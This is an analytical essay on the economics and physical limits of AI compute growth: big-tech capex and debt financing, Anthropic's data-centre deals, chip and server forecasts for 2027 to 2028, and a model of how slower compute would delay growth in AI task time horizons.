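For these companies and Oracle combined, the trends crossed in the third quarter of 2026, which matched that quarter's accounts. Alphabet and Meta went negative earlier than their own trends implied. One quarter isn't conclusive, since Alphabet also paid a European fine and bought parts for TPU systems it plans to sell.

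The gap widens quickly if the trends continue. Capex has been growing 70% a year and operating cash flow 23%, so the ratio of capex to cash flow rises by a factor of 1.38 a year (1.7 ÷ 1.23). One year after capex passes cash flow, the companies would need outside money or savings for 28% of their capex, and after two years for 48%. Bank of America's analysts expect a smaller gap. They estimate that capex in 2027 will reach as much as $1.163 trillion and exceed cash flow by about $163 billion, or 14% of capex, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

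The companies have given no exact forecasts for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies are likely to spend $1 trillion, and Mantell and Stewart report that five companies, including Oracle, would also spend more than $1 trillion if the trend continues. SpaceX, which owns Colossus 2, plans to raise its investment from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027.

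These companies can have negative free cash flow and still be profitable, because depreciation spreads the cost of chips over several years. All five were profitable when Epoch AI made its estimate. They can cover a cash shortfall by using their savings, borrowing or selling shares. Alphabet planned to raise $85 billion by selling securities, and Meta planned to raise $95 billion with the support of Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom.

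### The Bank of England's warning

On 26 November 2026 the Bank of England warned that this borrowing was making the financial system more fragile. The Bank estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). That is more than twice last year's amount and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Including chip makers and data-centre operators, the sector is borrowing more than most governments do in a year (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, 2026).

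The Bank of England estimates hyperscalers' potential exposure at slightly over $4 trillion, including bonds, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup loans, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Alphabet alone reported $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. Such contracts secure scarce chips and power but make it hard to cut spending quickly if demand is lower than expected.

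The Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular when a supplier helps pay for purchases of its own products. Suppose a chip maker guarantees a cloud company's rent so that the cloud company can open a data centre and fill it with the chip maker's GPUs. If AI revenue falls short, the chip maker both loses a customer and has to pay that customer's rent. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports that Nvidia's guarantees for other companies have raised this concern, and that some private credit funds have become more selective about which AI projects they lend to.

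Heavy borrowing could also make further borrowing more expensive. The Bank of England expects financing needs to grow in 2027 and thinks they could push up real interest rates worldwide, according to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*. Doubts about AI companies have done limited damage so far. They pulled major share indices down 4% to 6% over three months but had little effect on other markets, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

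### How Anthropic financed its data centres

Anthropic's experience suggests that lenders will fund very large projects even for a young company. In November 2025, it announced a $50 billion investment in US computing infrastructure, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt that investors provided for the project.

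The larger part paid for chips. A company set up for the purpose, AI XPV Platform, arranged to borrow $34.5 billion in stages, buy more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments go towards the loans, and lenders can claim the equipment if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom, which profits when Google deploys more TPUs, agreed to cover losses on most of the debt.

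| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No, and repaid last |

If the A2 lenders had demanded the B rate, the extra interest would have been $660 million a year (2.75% of $24 billion). That is about 1.4% of Anthropic's annualised revenue of more than $47 billion in May 2026. The guarantee made the loans cheaper, but the interest saving alone was too small to decide whether the project made sense. The guarantee may have had more effect on how much money the project could raise, because investors put up only $4.5 billion without it.

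Five developers borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of data centres. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent the buildings for Anthropic's use, and Google will cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. At the Lake Mariner site, TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75% interest to build 378 MW. Working with several developers let Anthropic use the power connections, permits and equipment they already had, instead of waiting for one company to obtain them all.

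Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the first limit on frontier compute in the near term. The Information, however, calls capital the primary bottleneck, citing Jensen Huang's estimate that 1 GW of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. Its article introduces a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, cloud companies much smaller than Google or Amazon. Both views could be right, since a small cloud company without a wealthy guarantor would find it harder to borrow than Anthropic did.

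The Anthropic case is also unusually favourable. Anthropic's revenue grew more than fivefold within months of the deals. No downturn has yet tested the guarantees, which resemble the links between companies that worry the Bank of England. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 GW this way by 2028. On the first deal's terms, that would require up to $690 billion of debt and $600 billion of guarantees. Lenders would probably have to accept far more of the risk themselves.

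### What fourfold growth would cost

Once the leading developers can't gain much more of the world's compute, theirs can keep growing fourfold a year only if the whole industry's does. The spending needed follows from

growth in capex = growth in compute ÷ growth in price-performance

If a dollar buys 1.3 to 1.5 times as much computing power each year, spending has to grow by a factor of 2.7 to 3.1. The table starts from $1 trillion a year, roughly the current rate of worldwide capital spending on AI.

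| | Capex if price-performance grows 1.5× a year | Capex if it grows 1.3× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $1.0 trillion | $1.0 trillion |
| After 1 year | $2.7 trillion | $3.1 trillion |
| After 2 years | $7.1 trillion | $9.5 trillion |
| After 3 years | $19 trillion | $29 trillion |

A trillion dollars is almost 1% of the world's yearly output, so spending would take up roughly 7% to 9% of that output in the second year and a fifth or more in the third. The table also understates the cost of the first step, because it quadruples yearly chip purchases rather than the total stock of chips. A stock that has been growing 2.5-fold a year is about 1.7 times the latest year's purchases. Quadrupling it means adding three times the existing stock, or five times those purchases, which would cost $3.3 trillion to $3.8 trillion.

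Power would be a problem even if investors provided the money. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the table's first-year spending would pay for 53 to 62 GW of new sites. About 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022, according to Epoch AI. If the same share of the new sites were built there, they would need 38 to 44 GW, about twice what Patel thinks the country can add in a year.

Recent spending growth is consistent with a slower pace. If capex rises 70% a year and price-performance improves by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5, yearly purchases of computing power grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.6. Epoch AI measures this growth at a factor of 2.5. If capex stopped growing, better chips would still increase purchases by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 a year, unless memory shortages raised prices enough to cancel the gain.

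## How long compute growth may last and what a slowdown would do

Most forecasters expect AI compute to keep growing fast through 2027, because buyers have already signed contracts for much of next year's construction. They are less sure about 2028, when slow permits, tighter lending and the size of the budgets could hold back new sites. Slower compute growth would probably slow AI progress too. The size of the effect depends on whether AI systems that do research can make up for a shortage of chips.

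### Forecasts from physical limits

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (August 2024) concluded that a training run of 2×10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. The study considered limits from electricity, chip production, training data and the delays when chips exchange results. Electricity and chip production were the tightest limits.

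Construction has kept up with that schedule. The study expected sites of 1 to 5 GW by 2030, and companies now build 1 GW sites in two years or less. Colossus 2 could perform about 1.3×10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in a run of 8.6 months, a fifteenth of the study's figure. If the largest site's computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, a single site could handle a run of the study's size by early 2029. At the GB200's present cost, that run would come to about $48 billion. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on all its compute in 2026.

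Known training runs have fallen behind. The largest, Grok 4's, used 1/400 of the compute forecast for 2030. To reach the forecast 2×10<sup>29</sup> FLOP in the four years after 2026, developers would have to increase the compute used in their largest runs about 4.5-fold each year.

The study assessed only whether such a training run was physically possible, not whether anyone would pay for it, so it can't settle how long compute growth will last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats slower, steady and much faster AI progress as all plausible up to 2030, and names shortages of data and energy as possible causes of a slowdown.

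### When the leading labs run out of room

A lab's compute can grow faster than the industry's only if the lab uses a larger share of the world's chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI argued that the leading labs' rapid compute growth must therefore slow within a few years unless chip production speeds up. Epoch AI doesn't sell chips, though OpenAI has funded one of its benchmarks.

In its example, the two largest labs start with 20% of the world's AI compute. They quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, so their share grows by a third each year (4 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.33).

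| Year | Compute of the two labs | World's compute | Labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| 1 | 4 | 15 | 27% |
| 2 | 16 | 45 | 36% |
| 3 | 64 | 135 | 47% |
| 4 | 256 | 405 | 63% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1,215 | 84% |

In the sixth year, the two labs would need more chips than exist.

The starting share is close to the real one. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Together they had 18% of the roughly 16 million H100e in operation, or 24% if new chips take six months to come online instead of three. But the world's compute has recently been growing 2.6-fold a year rather than threefold. If the labs still quadrupled theirs every year, they would have all the world's compute around the end of 2029.

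Other labs want the same chips. The five largest developers together had the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100 chips, or 38% of the total. If all five increased their compute fourfold a year, they would use all available compute by early 2028. Much of the remaining compute is committed to long cloud contracts or used by the systems that choose posts and advertisements for social media users.

The two leading labs' spending on compute showed no sign of slowing in 2026. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion that year, about three times what it spent in 2025. Anthropic's spending rose from around $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second and nearly $10 billion in the third. Chip rental prices also rose sharply during the year, so the amount of compute probably grew less than spending did.

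Anthropic got some of its new capacity from a competitor. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, possibly at a large premium. The deal increased Anthropic's share of the world's compute but did not increase the total.

Once the labs can no longer increase their share of the industry's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry's. The industry's total would keep growing for years even if worldwide spending on chips stopped rising. For example, if a dollar buys 40% more computing power each year and owners keep all their old chips running, a stock that had been growing 2.5-fold a year would grow by 84% in the first year of flat spending, 64% in the second and 55% in the third.

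### Orders and budgets for 2027 and 2028

Nvidia has estimated that the world will spend $3 trillion to $4 trillion a year on AI infrastructure by 2030. It sells the chips, so it gains if customers and suppliers believe the forecast. Even this estimate implies that spending growth will slow. Spending of about $1 trillion in 2026 would have to grow only 32% to 41% a year to reach that level, while the largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year.

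Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity also rose, from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters, with $203 billion due in its 2028 fiscal year, which begins in early 2027. Nvidia expects a gross margin of 72% to 73% that year, so parts worth $203 billion would support sales of roughly $740 billion. That is over 40% more than four quarters of sales at the $130 billion it forecasts for the current quarter. Commitments for the following fiscal year are only $92 billion. Companies usually order less that far ahead, but this still leaves much less firm evidence about calendar 2028.

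*受零部件缺货影响，野村下调Rubin出货目标19%* (杨, 2026) summarises forecasts by the Japanese broker Nomura. The Taiwanese news site UDN reports the latest forecasts from two competing research firms, TrendForce (*研調：美國晶片管制、資料中心建置變數 AI 供應鏈成長動能承壓*) and DIGITIMES (*輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追*).

| Forecaster | Commercial interest | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sells the chips | Its revenue up about 75% | – |
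| Nomura | Earns fees from share trading | AI servers up 54%, revenue from them up 143% | More projects at risk of delay |
| TrendForce | Sells market research to the industry | AI servers up almost 30%, capex up about 55% | AI servers up about 10%, capex up 14% |
| DIGITIMES | Sells market research to the industry | AI chips up 65%, Nvidia's up 12% | – |

TrendForce expects the capex of nine Chinese and US cloud companies to total about $1.46 trillion in 2027 and almost $1.67 trillion in 2028. It thinks contracts already signed will support chip shipments in 2027, but it sees a risk that cautious customers will start postponing projects in the second half of that year. It also expects stricter state rules on US data centres in 2028. Some lenders have already become more careful about financing GPUs.

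Nomura also sees permits as the main threat in 2028. EconoTimes' *Nomura Sees Greater Permitting Risk for Data Center Projects Planned for 2028* (2026) reports that Texas governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has proposed a moratorium on data centres in the state. It would reportedly spare projects already under construction, which helps explain why forecasters worry more about 2028 than 2027.

New US export rules also led DIGITIMES to cut its 2027 forecast for Nvidia by 500,000 GPUs. The rules require licences for advanced chips sent to five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, and make data centres disclose who rents their computing power. DIGITIMES estimates that buyers in China account for 15% to 25% of Nvidia's data-centre business through resale and rental abroad, although Nvidia reports that direct sales to China make up only 2.2%. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell many of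 the affected GPUs to other buyers.

### What these forecasts mean for compute

Rising prices inflate the revenue forecasts. Nomura expects AI server revenue to rise 143% and the number of servers 54%, which implies a 58% rise in the average price. Part of that increase pays for faster machines and part for more expensive memory and other components. When Nomura raised its 2027 revenue forecast by 32%, it raised its forecast for the number of servers by only about 5%.

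Chip counts have the opposite fault, because they leave out improvements in each chip. DIGITIMES forecasts 12% growth in Nvidia's chip shipments, but the computing power shipped would grow faster if Rubin rose from a fifth of shipments in 2026 to three-quarters in 2027, with GB300 making up the rest. In 8-bit arithmetic, a Rubin GPU has the computing power of 8.8 H100s, and a GB300 has that of 2.5. The average chip would therefore improve from about 3.8 to 7.2 H100 equivalents, and the total computing power shipped would roughly double. In 16-bit arithmetic, the total would grow by a factor of only about 1.4.

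The TrendForce forecast for 2028 would be harder to reconcile with present growth. If companies bought only 10% more servers of the same size, each server would need 2.3 times as much computing power for the industry to keep its 2.5-fold pace. Nvidia's plans make that jump less likely. The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year* cites a SemiAnalysis report that the company has delayed its next rack design to 2028 because the circuit boards are hard to make. Nvidia has also cancelled the four-die version of Rubin Ultra and kept a two-die version with about half the performance. Google, Amazon and AMD could fill some of the gap.

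### The record of earlier forecasts

Analysts have repeatedly underestimated capital spending by the largest cloud companies. Goldman Sachs found that the average forecast at the start of both 2024 and 2025 implied growth of about 20%, but actual growth exceeded 50% in both years. After two such years, spending is at least 56% higher than it would have been with 20% annual growth (1.5² ÷ 1.2² ≈ 1.56).

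Forecasts of AI server shipment growth for 2026 also rose. In October 2025, TrendForce's *Strong Demand from CSPs and Sovereign Cloud to Drive Over 20% Growth* (2025) forecast growth of more than 20%. The forecast was over 28% by January, in TrendForce's *Global AI Server Shipments Forecast to Grow Over 28% YoY in 2026* (2026), and 31% by August, according to Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026).

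TrendForce's capex forecasts rose even faster. Between August and October, it raised its 2026 forecast for the nine cloud companies from $887 billion to $957 billion and its 2027 forecast from about $1.3 trillion to over $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). It has since made a rare cut, lowering the 2027 forecast to $1.46 trillion. It also lowered its forecast of growth in server shipments in 2027 from 36% to almost 30%. Part of the capex cut is only a change in accounting, because Microsoft plans to rent more of its computing power, and rent counts as an operating expense.

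This record is a good reason not to rely on one firm's forecast that growth will fall to 10%. It is a weaker reason to expect the boom to continue, since forecasters who underestimate growth during a boom may still miss its end. In October, Nomura put the odds at 75% for continued investment, 20% for a slowdown in spending and 5% for a failure of financing, according to EconoTimes' *Nomura Puts Odds of Continued AI Investment at 75% Despite Funding Strain* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *AI boom faces new hurdle* reports that Nomura had argued earlier in the year that the cycle had not yet peaked.

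### Trend or lull

Later sales support the view that the weak signs of slowing up to mid-2026 reflected a lull before Rubin. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips grows 2.5-fold a year, or 26% a quarter. A dollar buys roughly 10% more computing power each quarter, so spending has to rise about 14% a quarter to keep that pace. NVIDIA's data-centre revenue rose 21% in the quarter that ended in October, to $107.6 billion, though price increases may account for some of the rise.

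The current quarter could look weak again. Nvidia forecasts a 12% rise in total revenue, but the quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13, so revenue per week would rise only about 4%. Nomura expects suppliers to deliver some Rubin racks in early 2027 instead of late 2026. EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026) reports that Nomura cut its 2026 forecast for Rubin chips from 2.02 million to 1.63 million, and blamed faulty memory, scarce packaging and difficulty cooling the racks. Nomura still raised its forecast for Nvidia's 72-chip racks over 2026 and 2027 from 128,000 to 135,000.

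Those extra racks depend heavily on a few customers with ambitious plans. SpaceX plans to expand from about 3 GW at the end of 2026 to more than 13 GW a year later, and Nomura thinks SpaceX and smaller cloud companies could buy 55% to 60% of Nvidia's racks in 2027. If chip sales stayed below trend after the delayed racks had shipped, weaker demand or financing would be the more likely cause.

Growth in the world's total compute has also slowed, from threefold in 2025 to 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. This would have happened even if sales had grown at a steady rate, because the surge of 2023 started from a small base. The total at first grew faster than yearly sales, and the two growth rates have since moved closer together.

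### How slower compute could slow progress

If compute growth slows, AI progress could suffer from more than the loss of bigger training runs, because labs also use compute to find better methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) expresses this idea as a formula for METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent can complete.

They start by assuming that the time horizon *Y* depends only on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms *A*:

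Y = F(A × C)

Let ε be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Then

growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

These are continuous growth rates, so a quantity that quadruples in a year has a rate of ln 4, or 1.39.

The next assumption is that algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute *E*. A standard formula from the economics of research gives

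growth of A ∝ E<sup>λ</sup> ÷ A<sup>β</sup>

More experiments speed up progress, while the division by A<sup>β</sup> means that each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Suppose experimental compute grows at a steady rate. If algorithms improve too slowly to keep up, the top of the fraction grows faster than the bottom, so progress speeds up. If they improve too fast, it slows down. Progress settles at the rate where top and bottom grow equally:

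growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

If training and experimental compute both grow at the same rate as total research compute, the two results combine into

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of compute

Both the time horizon and compute grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025, so under these assumptions ε must have been constant. The growth rate of the time horizon is then proportional to that of compute, so if compute growth halves, growth in the time horizon halves too.

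Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at 0.454, and they cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β at OpenAI. The multiplier is then 0.454 × 1.95 ≈ 0.89, which gives the following results:

| Yearly growth in research compute | Yearly growth in time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | 4.2× | 6 months |
| 4× | 3.4× | 7 months |
| 2.6× | 2.3× | 10 months |
| 2× | 1.9× | 14 months |
| 1.4× | 1.3× | 28 months |

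Fourfold growth, OpenAI's recent pace, gives the seven-month doubling time METR originally measured. A lab that could no longer grow faster than the industry, and only kept pace with it, would be in the third row, and a lab with a fixed budget would be in the last.

### The test on two model families

If ε is constant, models built with the same methods but different amounts of compute should lie on a straight line when compute and time horizon are both plotted on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two model families that each come in several sizes. They ran METR's tasks on the Llama models, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other time horizons from benchmark scores.

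A single slope for all 30 data points explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. The trend levelled off for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained its small and large models on the same amount of text, which left the large ones with too little data for their size. When Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this using Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, the figure rose to 95%.

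With an ε of 0.454, ten times the training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. The simple model of tasks with many independent steps predicts a much smaller gain. But the test involves only two families of fairly old models, and other theories would also produce a straight line. The evidence doesn't cover the second half of the argument, because comparing models built with the same methods can't show how labs find better methods.

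Some of the levelling off remained after the correction. If it is real, each further increase in compute lengthens the time horizon by less. In a version of the model that allows for this, the slowdown delays AI's ability to do week-long tasks by seven years instead of two.

### Month-long tasks in 2033

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending plans to 2030 and assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. On those plans, OpenAI's compute grows at about the old pace until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI would then reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute kept growing at its past rate. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

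Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how capable AI already is, and AI has since advanced faster than the paper's forecast. Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of roughly 16 hours in May 2026. A time horizon of one month of work, or about 167 hours, is 3.4 doublings longer. At one doubling every seven months, AI would reach it in the spring of 2028, before the slowdown in OpenAI's plan has much effect.

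A slowdown would delay when AI can do longer tasks. Suppose the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 14 months instead of every 7 from the end of 2028. AI could then complete tasks that take a person a year, or about 2,000 hours, in late 2031 instead of mid-2030.

### The model against the data of 2026

The time horizon has recently grown more than twice as fast as the formula predicts. In January, METR estimated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024. With compute growing fourfold a year, the formula gives a doubling time of about seven months.

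Faster compute growth can't explain the gap. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 4.5-fold in 2025, close to its earlier pace, and the company used a smaller share of it for research than in 2024. If that share fell from 70% to 50%, for example, research compute grew only 3.2-fold.

Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning probably explain much of the difference, and the formula omits the extra compute a model uses while it works. If these gains were a one-time jump, the old relation could return at a higher level. If they changed the multiplier, halving compute growth would still halve the growth of the time horizon, but from a much faster pace. Neither case justifies using the paper's dates unchanged, but a compute slowdown could still delay AI progress considerably, as the paper concludes.

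### Progress without more compute

Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their main model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more chips. The model's most disputable assumption is that only experimental compute produces better algorithms, so even a million excellent AI researchers would not speed up algorithmic progress.

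An appendix adds researchers to the formula. It replaces experimental compute with a mixture in which labour has a weight of 0.67 and compute 0.33, based on an estimate for OpenAI. Growth of the time horizon then depends on

1.31 × growth of compute + 0.64 × growth of research labour

OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, halving compute growth lowers time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so growth in the number of human researchers barely changes the result.

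AI systems that do research could remove most of the slowdown, because their number and skill can grow much faster than a company's staff. If they made effective research labour grow fivefold a year while compute only doubled, the expression would be just 9% lower than with fourfold compute growth and ordinary hiring.

Accelerating progress is harder to sustain with no new chips. Suppose compute is fixed and research labour grows in proportion to the efficiency of the algorithms, because the same chips can run more AI researchers. Progress then speeds up only if the weight of labour multiplied by λ ÷ β is greater than 1. With the estimates above, the product is 0.67 × 0.95 ≈ 0.64, so progress gradually slows. If better algorithms also let the same chips run proportionally more experiments, the figure rises to 0.95, which is close enough to 1 that a small error in the estimates could mean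 progress speeds up instead.

The calculation also assumes that labour can always partly substitute for compute. But a lab with thousands of good ideas may still have to test each one on a large cluster, particularly if the best methods show their value only at scale. Extra researchers would then mostly wait for chips. However, more capable researchers might design smaller experiments or choose better ones, which would reduce the compute needed for each discovery.

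The best recent evidence that AI labour matters is METR's October finding that research done by AI probably caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic. But Anthropic's compute was also growing very quickly, so the finding can't show what AI researchers would achieve with a fixed amount of compute. A lab whose compute stopped growing while its models kept improving at the same rate would provide much stronger evidence, but no leading lab is in that position.

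### Deliberate limits

Labs or governments could also slow progress on purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law that would let the government block risky training runs and make labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each one only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. Both proposals restrict models rather than purchases of chips, so labs could keep adding compute during a pause and train larger models when it ended. Amodei's waiting period would delay progress most if AI models doing research had become its main source, because labs couldn't use the best of them during the wait.
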